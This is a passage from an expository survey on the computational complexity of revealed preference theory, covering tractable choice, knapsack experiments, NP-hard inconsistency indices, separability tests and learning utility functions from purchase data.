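Every option pays with probability one third, so the investor learns nothing by considering the decisions separately. But the combination matters, because choosing A, B and A pays in every state, while choosing A, A and A pays in only two. With many decisions and states, finding the combination that pays in the most states is MAX2SAT, an NP-hard problem. Camara proves the theorem by reducing this problem and its minimising counterpart to the agent's choice.

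This result avoids the objection to Gilboa and colleagues' proof, because the utility function stays fixed and only the menus change.

Without symmetry, decisions can interact to some extent. Camara draws a graph with a node for each decision and a link between two decisions if the utility function can't be split into a part that doesn't depend on the first and a part that doesn't depend on the second. The graph's Hadwiger number is the size of the largest fully linked group that can be made by deleting nodes and links and merging linked nodes. Under a slightly stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, and allowing the agent some preparation for menus of each size, a rational agent is tractable exactly when this number grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of decisions.

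For example, a person's need for sunscreen and for a winter coat may both depend on where they live. If location is the only link between purchases, the Hadwiger number is 2, however many purchases there are. The person can work out the best purchases for each location separately, then choose where to live. If utility depends non-linearly on total income, every decision is linked to every other and the Hadwiger number equals the number of decisions.

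*Tractable Choice* says the results assume only that people can't quickly solve problems that no known algorithm solves quickly, which is weaker than assuming that people are Turing machines. An agent that solves 99 per cent of problems in a minute and guesses at the rest is tractable, but it does not maximise expected utility, since that requires the best choice every time. On this view, the objection that polynomial time is a worst-case standard is really an objection to the definition of rationality.

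### Doing better by choosing irrationally

An agent whose true objective is intractable could maximise an easier utility function, which keeps its choices consistent, or use a rule of thumb on the true objective. Camara proves that, for many objectives, no rational and tractable rule can guarantee any fixed share of the best attainable value, while some tractable but irrational rules guarantee at least half.

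Suppose the investor who needs an income of 1 faces 100 decisions and 100 equally likely states. In each decision, option A pays 1 in states 1 and 2, while option B pays 1 only in the state with the same number as the decision. An investor who brackets narrowly compares a 2 per cent chance of being paid with a 1 per cent chance and takes A every time. This investor has only a 2 per cent chance of any income, whereas taking B every time would have guaranteed an income of 1. With more decisions and states, the investor's share of the best attainable value falls towards zero.

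A greedy investor makes the decisions in order, each time choosing the option that adds most to expected utility given its earlier choices. It chooses A in the first decision. Neither option adds anything in the second, and it chooses B from the third onwards, so it also secures an income in every state.

Greedy rules do not always do so well. If the first of two decisions offers a payment in state 1 or state 2, and the second offers one only in state 1, a greedy investor may pick state 1 twice and get half of what was possible. A greedy investor never gets less than half, because at each step the rejected option would have added no more than the chosen one.

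Camara's main example is an insurer deciding which of many contracts to accept, with utility equal to the logarithm of a constant plus its total income. A greedy rule again guarantees half the optimum, and no rationalisable rule guarantees any fixed share of it. An analyst who tested the greedy insurer's choices against expected utility theory could find violations and call the insurer irrational, even though it was serving its objective better than a consistent insurer could.

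### Refutations short enough to check

In *Tractable Falsifiability*, Gradwohl and Shmaya propose a stricter version of the philosopher Karl Popper's demand that a theory be open to refutation. Whenever observations contradict the theory, there should be a short proof of the contradiction. Otherwise, researchers could already have the evidence against a false theory and still be unable to show that it is false.

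When goods are divisible, a short proof can show whether a record of purchases is consistent with utility maximisation. If the record violates GARP, the proof is a cycle of revealed preferences with at least one strict link. The cycle need not visit any observation twice, so checking it takes at most 10,000 cost comparisons for a record of 10,000 purchases. Consistency can be proved by giving two Afriat numbers per observation, which anyone can check against Afriat's inequalities.

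*Descriptive complexity and revealed preference theory* (Galambos, 2019) shows that it is NP-complete to decide whether players' observed choices in a set of games could all be Nash equilibria, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. A set of preferences that fits the choices is a short proof of consistency. But if every inconsistent record also had a short proof of inconsistency, every "no" answer to a problem in NP would have a short proof too, which most computer scientists doubt. Even so, *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (Akgün and Gerasimou, 2026) applies constraint programming, a general method for searching through combinations, directly to computationally hard models of choice.

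By this standard, no finite data set can refute the claim that an agent's choice rule is tractable, since the agent could have memorised its answers. But a single choice can violate Camara's combination of assumptions. Suppose a fair coin decides the payoffs of two assets, and an agent must choose between two lotteries. In the first lottery, both assets pay 1 on heads and nothing on tails. In the second, one asset pays 0.99 on heads and the other pays 0.99 on tails. An agent with utility f(x₁) + f(x₂) considers each asset's chances separately, so it must take the first lottery if it prefers more income. Many cautious investors would take the second because it pays 0.99 either way.

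Unless P = NP, an investor who does so, likes more income and doesn't care which asset it comes from can't both be tractable and maximise expected utility exactly. The choice doesn't show which assumption is wrong. In the consumer theorem the analyst could always switch to a more convenient utility function, but here choices between pairs of lotteries determine the utility function up to its scale and starting point.

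### People solving knapsack problems

Laboratory experiments can go further because the experimenter sets the objective. In a knapsack experiment, participants try to pack the most valuable load within a weight limit. *How Computational Complexity Can Restore General Equilibrium in Markets with Indivisible Goods* (Bossaerts, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2016 study by Murawski and Bossaerts in which 20 participants attempted problems with ten items. On average, each participant tried 3.6 per cent of the item combinations that fitted within the limit, though the group as a whole tried 42.1 per cent.

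Researchers rate an instance's difficulty by the fewest items that someone must put in first for a greedy method to complete the best selection. The method adds items in descending order of value per unit of weight and skips any that no longer fit. An instance has difficulty 0 if the method finds the best selection without help. The following example has a budget of 2.80 in place of a weight limit, and the buyer keeps any unspent money.

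| Good | Payoff | Price | Net gain per unit of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 1.20 | 0.40 | 2.00 |
| M | 2.40 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| H | 3.00 | 1.60 | 0.88 |

The greedy method buys L and M, worth 4.80 together. Starting with H and continuing greedily gives H and L, worth 5.00. The best pair is H and M, worth 5.40. The buyer reaches it only by choosing both goods at the start, so the difficulty is 2.

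*How General Equilibrium in Markets with Indivisible Goods Obtains at the Cost* (Bossaerts, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2024) reports that people often miss the best selection even in small problems, though they do much better than trial and error would. It pools six studies with 4,705 attempts and finds that one extra step of difficulty lowers the value people reach, as a share of the best possible, as much as adding five items does, and lengthens the time they spend as much as adding one item does. These pooled figures are unpublished, and they measure how close people came to the optimum, not how often they reached it.

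The experiments do not contradict the tractability theorem. They show people failing to maximise an objective that the experimenter gave them, while the theorem concerns whether any utility function fits their choices. Someone who takes L and M in the example could like those goods more than H. The experimenter rules this out by assuming that participants want the higher payoff, so a single choice is enough to reveal a mistake. The theorem applies to an observer who must infer what the agent wants from prices and purchases alone.

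A participant may make a mistake out of boredom, so a single mistake doesn't show a limit on computation. The stronger evidence is that performance falls as the instances get harder.

### A market that may depend on hard problems

Bossaerts and colleagues argue that such mistakes can affect prices. In their laboratory market, consumers with identical payoffs and equal cash buy three indivisible goods from sellers who have no use for them. There are two units of each good for every three consumers, and each consumer earns a payoff only on the first unit of each good.

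If each consumer has the payoffs in the table and 2.80 in cash, no prices balance supply and demand when everyone chooses optimally. The six units must be divided into three different pairs, so identical consumers must find all three pairs equally good. This requires each good's value to exceed its price by the same amount. For a consumer to afford both H and M, that amount must be at least 1.30, but L is worth only 1.20, so its price would have to be negative. If each consumer has 3.20 in cash, prices of 0.10, 1.30 and 1.90 balance supply and demand.

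Bossaerts and colleagues propose that markets can still settle if prices make the best bundle hard to find. Some consumers stop searching early and take L and M, others get as far as H and L, and the most persistent find H and M. Demand then spreads across the goods, and consumers who put in more effort earn more. At the prices in the table, the three pairs leave consumers with 4.80, 5.00 and 5.40, respectively.

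The experiment had 180 participants in ten sessions, each with 16 trading periods. In half the sessions, consumers had enough cash for an ordinary equilibrium to exist. Bossaerts and colleagues reported in 2024 that sellers sold about 90 per cent of their goods. Consumers finished with a pair of different goods 68.6 per cent of the time, and the three pairs were about equally common (463, 523 and 495 cases). Where an ordinary equilibrium existed, the equilibrium price of L was 0.10, but L traded at five to ten times that.

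The evidence that the market rewarded effort is weaker. The estimated long-run gain from holding H and M over H and L was between £0.42 and £0.84 in all 20 combinations of session and payoffs, and statistically significant in 19. The gain from holding the middle pair over the lowest was positive and significant in only 5 combinations, and the estimate was negative in another 5. In the sessions where consumers had more cash, the budget problems were also further from the region that Bossaerts and colleagues identify as hardest.

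With three goods there are only eight combinations, which a person could check on paper, and NP-hardness concerns how difficulty grows with the size of a problem, not how hard a problem of fixed size is. Prices also changed during each three-minute period. H and M was usually the most expensive pair as well as the one rated hardest to find. A consumer who ended with L and M may have missed the better pair, or may have found it but been too late to buy at a good price, and final holdings alone are not enough to tell which.

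## The cost of measuring inconsistency and of testing for more structure

Records of real purchases usually violate GARP, so economists have designed indices that measure how far a record is from consistency. They also test narrower hypotheses than utility maximisation, such as that an agent's taste in food does not depend on what it spends on clothes. These indices and tests start from the same revealed preferences as the GARP test, but most are much harder to compute.

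### Five indices for one violation

The inconsistent two-purchase record illustrates how the main indices work. The agent bought (4, 1) at prices (2, 1) and (1, 4) at prices (1, 2). Each time it spent 9, and the other bundle would have cost 6.

The Afriat efficiency index is the largest share of each budget that the analyst can keep while the data pass GARP. Here it is 2/3. At that share the agent has 6 to spend, exactly the cost of the other bundle, so neither revealed preference is strict. Any larger share makes both strict again. In some records the data pass at every share below the index but fail at the index itself. If the other bundle had cost 50 per cent of the budget on one occasion and 60 per cent on the other, the index would be 60 per cent, and the data would pass only below that share.

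Varian's index allows the share to differ between observations, and the analyst looks for the shares closest to 1. Here that means keeping all of one budget and cutting the other to just under 2/3, so the cuts total about 1/3 rather than 2/3.

The Houtman–Maks index drops whole observations, without changing the budgets, to find the largest share that are consistent together. Each of the two purchases is consistent on its own but the two together are not, so that share is 1/2.

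The money pump index measures how much money a trader could extract from the agent. Suppose the trader starts with the bundle (4, 1). At prices (2, 1), the trader sells this bundle to the agent for 9 and buys (1, 4) on the market for 6. At prices (1, 2), the trader sells (1, 4) to the agent for 9 and buys (4, 1) on the market for 6. The trader ends with the original bundle and a profit of 6 out of the 18 the agent spent.

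Dean and Martin's *Measuring Rationality with the Minimum Cost of Revealed Preference Violations* introduces the minimum cost index, which discards single comparisons between bundles rather than whole purchases. The cost of discarding a comparison is the amount the agent would have saved by buying the other bundle, which is 3 here. Discarding one comparison breaks the cycle, so the index is 3 out of 18.

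| Index | Value in the example | Difficulty in general |
|---|---|---|
| Afriat efficiency | 2/3 | Polynomial |
| Varian | 1 and just under 2/3 | NP-hard |
| Houtman–Maks | 1/2 | NP-hard, even to approximate |
| Money pump | 6/18 | Mean and median NP-hard, maximum and minimum polynomial |
| Minimum cost | 3/18 | NP-hard |

The indices can differ widely for the same agent. If we add 98 purchases that create no further violations, the Afriat index stays at 2/3 but the Houtman–Maks index rises to 99/100.

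An index value such as 0.9 also means little on its own, because some sets of budgets make violations unlikely however the agent chooses. Smeulders notes that analysts therefore compare it with the values for many simulated shoppers who choose at random. They have to compute the index for each simulated shopper, so speed matters even when the original record is short.

### Why the Afriat index is easy

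The Afriat index is a single number between 0 and 1, and raising it can only add revealed preferences. As the index rises, the data therefore switch from passing GARP to failing it at most once.

The switch can only happen at a share where some bundle becomes affordable. For each pair of observations, this share is the cost of one observation's bundle at the other's prices, divided by what the agent spent in that other observation. Cherchye and colleagues sort these ratios and test the data at the middle one. The answer lies in the upper half if the data pass and in the lower half if they fail, and the search repeats on that half. A thousand observations give at most 999,000 ratios, so about 20 tests are enough. With the GARP test based on strongly connected components, the calculation takes on the order of n² log n steps for n observations.

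Varian had earlier suggested repeatedly halving the interval between 0 and 1, which comes within a thousandth of the exact value after ten tests. Cherchye and colleagues knew of no published method that found the exact value in polynomial time.

The search works because it is over a single number. Varian's index has a separate share for each observation, so the analyst must choose which budgets to cut, and cutting one may remove the need to cut several others. The Houtman–Maks index requires the same kind of choice, with each share either 0 or 1.

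### A hard problem written as purchases

To prove that computing the Houtman–Maks index is NP-hard, Cherchye and colleagues start from the independent set problem, which is also NP-hard. An example of this problem is a host who knows which pairs of guests quarrel and wants to invite as many guests as possible without inviting both members of any such pair.

Each guest becomes one good and one purchase. In the purchase for guest i, the agent buys one unit of good i at a price of 1. At the time of that purchase, the goods of guests who quarrel with i cost very little, and every other guest's good costs 2. Suppose there are four guests, and guest 1 quarrels with 2, 2 with 3, and 3 with 4.

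| Purchase | Price of good 1 | Price of good 2 | Price of good 3 | Price of good 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit of good 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 2 | 2 |
| One unit of good 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 2 |
| One unit of good 3 | 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| One unit of good 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.1 | 1 |

The agent paid 1 for good 1 when good 2 cost 0.1, and paid 1 for good 2 when good 1 cost 0.1, so these purchases contradict each other. The purchases of goods 1 and 3 are consistent, because each time the other good cost more than the agent spent. A set of purchases is therefore consistent exactly when no two of the corresponding guests quarrel. In this example the largest consistent set contains two purchases, so the index is 1/2. A fast method for computing the index could therefore also be used to find, for any guest list, the largest number of guests who can be invited without a quarrel.

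The same prices show that computing Varian's index is NP-hard. To stop the purchases of two quarrelling guests from conflicting, the analyst has to cut the share of at least one of them to 0.1 or less. If the low price is less than 1 divided by the number of guests, the shares cut this far add up to less than 1. All the shares together can then total k or more only if the purchases of at least k guests keep larger shares, and no two of those guests can quarrel.

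Cherchye and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a consistent set whose size is at least a fixed fraction of the largest one's, however small that fraction is.

Approximation is slightly easier if the analyst counts the purchases to delete instead of those to keep. *Testing Consumer Rationality using Perfect Graphs and Oriented Discs* (Boodaghians and Vetta, 2015) cites an algorithm that exceeds the minimum number of deletions by at most a factor that grows only slightly faster than log n. This does not guarantee a similar result for the number of purchases kept, because a small relative error in one count can be a large one in the other. Suppose an algorithm deletes at most twice as many purchases as necessary. If the minimum is 10 out of 1,000, the algorithm keeps at least 980, but if the minimum is 900, it may keep none, although 100 could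 be kept.

### Two goods or three

The guest-list construction needs as many goods as purchases. With that many goods, purchases can produce any pattern of revealed preferences, but with fewer goods some patterns are impossible. Boodaghians and Vetta found that the smallest set of purchases whose deletion leaves a consistent record can be computed in polynomial time when there are two goods, but that the problem is NP-complete when there are three or more.

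With two goods, the weak axiom is enough, so the analyst can ignore longer cycles, link each contradictory pair of purchases, and look for the smallest set of purchases that includes at least one end of every link. This is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard for arbitrary networks, but the geometry of two goods rules out the difficult networks.

We can see how by plotting the bundles with good 1 on the horizontal axis. If two purchases contradict each other, neither bundle contains the other, so one lies to the right of the other and below it. Boodaghians and Vetta show that if purchase B contradicts both A and C, but A and C do not contradict each other, then A and C lie on the same side of B.

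This rules out a ring of five purchases in which each contradicts only its two neighbours. Every purchase in the ring would have both neighbours on its left or both on its right. If a purchase has both neighbours on its right, each of them has that purchase on its left, and so must have both of its own neighbours on its left. The two types would therefore have to alternate around the ring, which is impossible with an odd number of purchases.

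Boodaghians and Vetta use this argument and a similar one to prove that the network is perfect. A network is perfect if, in every part of it, the number of colours needed to give linked nodes different colours equals the size of the largest fully linked group. A method from the 1980s solves vertex cover on perfect networks in polynomial time.

A third good allows more complicated patterns. If all the bundles lie on the side of a ball facing the origin, the budget plane through each bundle slices a cap off the ball, and the agent could afford the bundles on that cap. When the surface is drawn flat, each purchase becomes a disc with the chosen bundle on its edge, and that bundle is revealed preferred to every other bundle in the disc. Boodaghians and Vetta arrange overlapping discs to represent a logical formula. Deleting a given number of purchases can make the record consistent exactly when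 some assignment of true-or-false values to the variables makes the formula true.

An experiment with two goods is therefore on the easy side of the boundary, while a supermarket record is on the hard side.

### Pricing cycles and discarding comparisons

A record can contain many cycles, each with its own money-pump cost. Echenique, Lee and Shum, who introduced the index in 2011, proposed reporting the mean or median cost. Calculating either quickly becomes impractical as the number of purchases grows. If ten purchases all contradict one another, they form 1,112,073 different cycles. Smeulders quotes Echenique, Lee and Shum as saying that they checked only cycles of two, three or four purchases, or 1,545 in this example.

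Smeulders proves that the mean and median money pump costs of violations are NP-hard to compute, while the costs of the most and least severe violations are not. *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues, 2013) proposes using these maximum and minimum costs instead.

One way to find the maximum is to narrow it down by repeated guesses. Suppose the first guess is 20 per cent of spending. For each revealed preference, we subtract 20 per cent of what the agent spent from the amount it could have saved. If the results add up to more than zero around some cycle, that cycle costs more than 20 per cent of spending. In the two-purchase record, each step gives 3 − 1.8 = 1.2, so the guess is too low. At one third, each step gives exactly zero, so the maximum is one third. Shortest-path methods can detect a cycle with a positive total without listing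 every cycle.

The minimum cost index is hard to compute because one comparison may belong to many cycles. *Note on goodness-of-fit measures for the revealed preference test* (Shiozawa, 2015) proves this hardness with a construction similar to the guest list. In each purchase, the agent buys one unit of a different good at a price of 2, while every other good costs either 1 or 3. Each revealed preference then costs 1 to discard, so the index is the smallest number of arrows whose removal leaves a network without cycles. Finding this number is a well-known NP-hard problem. Dean and Martin compute the index by solving a set-covering problem, which is also NP-hard but has good algorithms because it has been studied thoroughly.

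### Integer programming in practice

Analysts can still compute these indices for particular records, even though computing them in general is NP-hard. Demuynck and Rehbeck (2021), in *Computing Revealed Preference Goodness of fit Measures with Integer Programming*, use integer programs, which are linear programs in which some unknowns must be whole numbers.

The Houtman–Maks index shows how this can work. For each observation t, let a(t) be 1 if the analyst keeps the purchase and 0 if not, and let v(t) be a utility number between 0 and 1. The program maximises the sum of the a(t), subject to two kinds of condition:

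- If bundle s cost exactly what the agent spent at t, then v(t) ≥ v(s) − (1 − a(t)).
- If bundle s cost less, then v(t) ≥ v(s) + 1/n − (1 − a(t)) × (1 + 1/n).

When a(t) is 1, these conditions require bundle t to score at least as high as every bundle it is revealed preferred to, and higher by at least 1/n if the preference is strict. When a(t) is 0, the right-hand side is never above zero, so the conditions have no effect. There are at most n(n − 1) conditions, however many cycles the record contains.

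A solver typically begins by allowing each a(t) to be a fraction, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program. For the two-purchase record, the best fractional total is 4/3, so a whole-number solution can keep at most one purchase. Keeping one is clearly possible, so the solver can stop. With a larger record, it sets one of the a(t) to 0 and then to 1, and solves each case the same way. It abandons a case once the fractional total rules out improving on a solution already found.

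This may still take exponential time, but the solver often needs to examine only a small part of the possible selections, and it can still report a bound if it runs out of time. Smeulders quotes a 2014 study by Choi and colleagues that, for a few subjects, gave only upper bounds on the consistent set because its algorithm was so slow.

### Weak separability

A utility function is weakly separable if the agent's ranking of bundles within one group of goods does not depend on how much the agent has of other goods. For example, someone may prefer two apples and a pear to one apple and two pears, however often they go to the cinema. In *Testing for Separability Is Hard*, Echenique (2014) points out that economists assume weak separability whenever they study supermarket purchases without data on the rest of a household's spending, but almost never test the assumption.

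He proves that testing it is NP-complete even with nine goods. The proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether true-or-false variables can be assigned values that satisfy every clause in a list. An example of a clause is "x is true, or y is false, or z is true".

For each variable, Echenique creates two bundles of the first two goods, such as (1, 1) and (1.5, 2/3), that the purchases do not rank. The variable is true if the agent prefers one bundle and false if it prefers the other. Separability forces the agent to rank the two bundles the same way whatever it has of the remaining goods, so the variable has the same value in every clause.

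Each clause becomes three short chains of revealed preferences. The last bundle in one chain and the first in the next differ only in the first two goods, so whether the chains join depends on how the agent ranks the bundles that represent the variables. Echenique chooses the prices so that all three chains join into a cycle only if every part of the clause is false. The purchases have a separable rationalisation exactly when the agent can rank these bundles without creating a cycle in any clause, and therefore when the puzzle has a solution.

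A more restrictive hypothesis can be easier to test. Utility is additively separable if it is the sum of one function of the first group of goods and another function of the second. When both functions are concave, the analyst can write Afriat inequalities for each group using the same multipliers λ(t). The unknowns enter these inequalities linearly, so linear programming can determine whether a solution exists. The corresponding inequalities for weak separability contain products of unknowns.

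Homothetic utility is also easy to test. It means that multiplying two bundles by the same number never changes which is better. At each step of a cycle of purchases, the test divides what the next bundle would have cost by what the agent spent. The product of these ratios must be at least 1 for every cycle. In the two-purchase record the product is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, so the data fail. Cherchye and colleagues show that the Afriat index for this hypothesis is the lowest geometric mean of the ratios around any cycle, which takes on the order of n³ steps to find.

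### Households, several criteria and games

A household's purchases may reflect several people's preferences. In one simple model, a single member makes each purchase, but the analyst does not know which one. The two-purchase record is consistent with this model, since one member could have bought (4, 1) and another (1, 4). With a longer record, the analyst has to divide the purchases into consistent groups, one for each member.

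At the guest-list prices, a group of purchases is consistent only if none of the guests in it quarrel. Dividing the record among three members so that each member's purchases are consistent is therefore the same as colouring a network with three colours so that linked nodes get different colours, which is NP-hard. Smeulders credits Rahul Deb with proving that the problem is NP-hard even for two members.

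Other household models let members share each purchase, so the observer has to consider every way of dividing the goods. Talla Nobibon and Spieksma proved in 2010 that testing the general version is NP-hard. Smeulders finds that testing is easy for two-member households if it checks only for contradictions between pairs of choices, as the weak axiom does. The hypothesis is more specific if the observer knows which goods the members share and which they consume separately, but then even the pairwise test is NP-hard.

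One person can also use more than one criterion. In a shortlisting model, an agent eliminates some options by one criterion and chooses from the rest by another. In a three-option example from Akgün and Gerasimou, the agent picks x over y, y over z, and z over x, and picks x when all three are available. No single ranking explains these choices, but the agent may first eliminate z whenever y is available, and then choose by the ranking z, x, y, from best to worst.

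Akgün and Gerasimou cite Demuynck's result that a computer can test in polynomial time whether shortlisting explains a set of choices. Finding the closest explanation of choices that fail the test, or listing all the explanations of those that pass, is harder. They also study limited attention, in which the agent has one ranking but doesn't notice every option. With only four options, there are over 630 million combinations of rankings and possible attention patterns. Their constraint-programming method rules out large groups of combinations at once, and using it to analyse two experiments with four and five options took a few hours on an ordinary laptop.

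Games raise a similar difficulty. If the players could have reached an outcome but did not, the analyst may want to infer that it was not a Nash equilibrium. At least one player would then have gained by changing strategy, but the analyst cannot tell from the record which one. Each such outcome resembles a 3-SAT clause, which requires at least one of its literals to be true without specifying which.

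Galambos proved that testing for Nash play is NP-complete and concluded that, unless P = NP, no axiom like SARP can characterise it. SARP is quick to check because it concerns a relation that the analyst can read directly from prices and purchases. If a similar axiom characterised Nash play, checking it would solve an NP-complete problem in polynomial time. The same reasoning applies to weak separability and to the NP-hard household models. Exact tests of these hypotheses exist, but they have to search through the possible rankings or divisions that the data leave open.

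### A survey with an unknown ideal point

Having to fill in missing information does not always make a test hard. *A Polynomial-Time Test for Peak-Oriented Rationalizability* (He and Hu, 2026) studies a test that needs far fewer cases than the exponentially many it seems to require.

Avner Seror introduced the test, which applies to people who answer the same survey several times under different constraints. In one round, for example, a respondent's answers to two questions might have to add up to 6. Seror assumes that the respondent has an ideal set of answers, which the analyst does not know, and a concave utility function that peaks at those answers. A higher answer is not always better, as it would be with ordinary goods, because it may go past the ideal.

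Suppose the respondent answers (3, 3) when the total must be 6, and (8, 7) when it must be 15. In each round, the model requires the ideal answers to be either both at least as high as the actual answers or both at least as low. If they are at least as high, the analyst treats higher answers as better in that round, and if they are at least as low, the analyst treats lower answers as better. Once this direction is known for every round, the analyst can run an ordinary GARP test. But each round has two possible directions, so 20 rounds give 2²⁰ combinations, just over a million.

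Most of these combinations are impossible. If the ideal answer to the first question is below 3, lower is better in both rounds. If it is between 3 and 8, higher is better in the first round and lower is better in the second. If it is above 8, higher is better in both. The remaining combination, lower in the first round and higher in the second, would need an ideal answer that is both below 3 and above 8. If the ideal answer is exactly 3, the second question determines the direction for the first round.

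He and Hu turn this argument into a search that goes through the questions in order and looks at later ones only where earlier answers match the ideal. They prove that with m questions and n rounds, at most 2(m + 1)n combinations are possible, or 440 for 10 questions and 20 rounds. The analyst runs a GARP test for each, then checks separately whether the ideal could be one of the answers the respondent gave. If the data pass, a linear program finds a utility function.

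Measuring inconsistency remains NP-hard in this model. He and Hu convert any T ordinary purchases into T survey rounds with the same pattern of revealed preferences. They then add T + 1 identical rounds in which the respondent gives the highest possible answer to every question. The largest consistent set must include some of these added rounds, since without them it could have at most T members. Including them restricts the ideal point so that higher answers are better in every original round the set keeps. The largest consistent set of survey rounds therefore has exactly T + 1 more members than the largest consistent set of purchases, so a fast way to find the size of the survey set would also compute the ordinary Houtman–Maks index. He and Hu suggest developing an integer program for the survey index, as researchers have done for other NP-hard problems in revealed preference.

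## What finite choices can and cannot identify about an agent's values

The tests and indices described so far measure how well some utility function can explain a record of choices. Identifying what the agent values is harder, usually because information is missing rather than because the computation takes too long. More data can narrow down the agent's preferences if it is a utility maximiser, but if it may not be one, even a complete account of everything it would ever do does not determine its values.

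### Bounds on preferences and on demand

Many utility functions usually fit the same purchases, but they all rank some pairs of bundles the same way. Varian's *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis* (1982) showed how to recover preferences and forecast demand without assuming any particular formula for utility.

In the three purchases that illustrated Afriat's theorem, the agent bought A (3, 3) at prices (1, 1), B (4, 1) at prices (1, 2) and C (1, 2) at prices (2, 1). We can use these purchases to compare other bundles with (2, 2), which the agent never bought. The bundle (2, 2) would have cost 4 at A's prices, and the agent spent 6, so A is strictly better. At B's prices it would have cost 6, exactly what the agent spent, so B is at least as good. Any bundle that contains A or B is therefore at least as good as (2, 2). Since (2, 2) has more of the first good than C and the same amount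 of the second, it is better than C and than everything the agent could have afforded when it bought C, such as (0, 4).

Every monotone utility function that fits the data agrees on these rankings, but the data do not settle others. Afriat's function assigns −1 to (1, 4) and −2 to (2, 2), while another monotone utility function that fits the data ranks (2, 2) higher. Such a function exists because the three purchases would be consistent with a fourth in which the agent bought (2, 2) at prices (3, 1), when (1, 4) would have been cheaper.

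The same reasoning gives bounds on demand. Suppose the agent now has 9 to spend at prices (2, 1). It can afford A, which costs 9, so whatever it buys must be at least as good as A. Any bundle with fewer than six units in total was cheaper than A when the agent bought A, and so is worse. An agent that spends the whole 9 must therefore buy at most three units of good 1 and at least three of good 2, which rules out a third of the budget line. If the agent instead has 10 to spend at prices (3, 2), the only observed bundle it can afford is C, and the three purchases don't rule out any point on the budget line.

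These bounds are easy to compute. The new bundle is revealed preferred to every observed bundle the agent can afford at the new prices, and to any others linked to those by a chain of revealed preferences. At the prices where the agent chose each of these bundles, the new bundle must cost at least as much as the agent spent, or strictly more if the chain contains a strict preference. These conditions are linear in the new quantities, so linear programs can find the smallest and largest amount of each good that the agent might buy.

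The bounds assume that the agent maximises utility. Aguiar, Hjertstrand and Serrano (2019) show that the bounds may not be informative enough when choices satisfy only the weak axiom, and derive new ones from a model with a separate "local" utility function for each pair of choices.

### Why passing GARP does not ensure good prediction

Suppose that prices are always (1, 1), income varies between 1 and 2, and the agent spends everything on one of the two goods each time. Any pattern of such choices satisfies GARP, as with the earlier 1,000 purchases at fixed prices and rising incomes. An observer who has seen purchases at 100 different incomes can fit a concave, monotone utility function to them, but has no basis for predicting the choice at another income. Even if the agent bought good 1 all 100 times, buying good 2 next would be as consistent with GARP as buying good 1 again.

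Beigman and Vohra (2006), in *Learning from revealed preference*, treat this as a problem in statistical learning theory. An unknown probability distribution generates prices and budgets. The observer sees a sample of budgets and the bundle the agent bought under each, and must produce a rule that, with high probability, predicts the agent's purchases well for most new budgets from the same distribution. Beigman and Vohra prove that the class of all demand functions has unbounded complexity, so no finite sample is large enough to learn it.

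The measure of complexity is the fat-shattering dimension, which here means the largest number of budgets at which functions in the class can produce every combination of clearly high and clearly low demand for a good. In the example, demand for good 1 can be zero or the whole budget in any combination across any number of incomes, so the dimension is infinite. If there are a million equally likely incomes and the observer has seen 1,000 purchases, almost every later budget will be one the observer has not seen. If a separate fair coin toss decided which good the agent buys at each income, no rule could predict the choices on those unseen budgets correctly more than half the time on average.

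Zadimoghaddam and Roth (2012), in *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference*, see Afriat's method as overfitting, which means it matches the details of past data without capturing the pattern behind them. The utility functions it produces take about as much space to describe as the data. The paper connects this to the tractability theorem, since if an agent somehow maximises an intractable utility, a tractable function can fit its past choices but can't predict its later ones.

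Beigman and Vohra also found that learning becomes possible if a condition limits how far demand can jump. The fat-shattering dimension is then finite, and the observer needs only a finite sample. In the example, suppose that a small rise in income can shift only a small part of the agent's spending from one good to the other. An observer who has seen purchases at closely spaced incomes then knows roughly what the agent buys at incomes in between.

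### How much data simple utility functions need

Restricting the utility function to a simple form makes learning much easier. With a linear utility function, each unit of a good has a fixed value, and the agent buys goods in order of value per unit of money. Zadimoghaddam and Roth assume that one unit of each good is available and use this order to compare goods in pairs.

If a shopper buys more coffee than tea when coffee costs 3 and tea costs 2, coffee must be worth at least 1.5 times as much as tea to them. If they later buy more tea than coffee at prices of 4 and 2, coffee is worth at most twice as much. The algorithm keeps the tightest bounds for each pair of goods and predicts using any values that satisfy them all. For this pair, it can predict incorrectly only if the new price ratio is between 1.5 and 2. Such ratios are probably uncommon in purchases where the order of the two goods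 matters, because otherwise the sample would probably have included some and narrowed the gap.

For d goods and an error rate of ε, Zadimoghaddam and Roth prove that on the order of d² log(d²/ε)/ε observations are enough. *Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences* (Balcan, Daniely and colleagues, 2014) reduces this to d/ε and proves this rate is the best possible. With 100 goods and an error rate of 1 per cent, the requirement falls from about 14 million observations to about 10,000, ignoring constant factors. The paper's algorithm is a version of the support vector machine, a standard classification method, and runs in polynomial time. The paper also bounds the number of observations needed when goods come only in whole units, but without a fast algorithm.

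An observer can predict an agent's choices well without identifying the agent's values. If coffee never costs between 1.5 and 2 times as much as tea, the observer can predict which of the two a shopper will buy first without learning whether coffee is worth 1.6 or 1.9 times as much to the shopper. The prediction may fail if the price ratio moves into that range, because the guarantee covers only the distribution that produced the sample.

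An observer who can set the prices can learn more. If coffee is known to be worth between 1.5 and 2 times as much as tea to the buyer, pricing it at 1.75 times the price of tea would halve that range. Repeating this would soon give the exact ratio if the values have a limited number of digits. Balcan and colleagues work out how many purchases are needed in each setting for four well-known families of utility functions.

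| Utility function | Purchases at random budgets, to predict with error rate ε | Purchases at budgets the observer chooses, to identify the function |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | d/ε | nd |
| Separable piecewise-linear, with at most κ segments per good | κd/ε, if the observer knows the segment lengths | nκd |
| Constant elasticity of substitution (CES) | d/ε, if the observer knows ρ | A fixed number |
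| Leontief | A fixed number | A fixed number |

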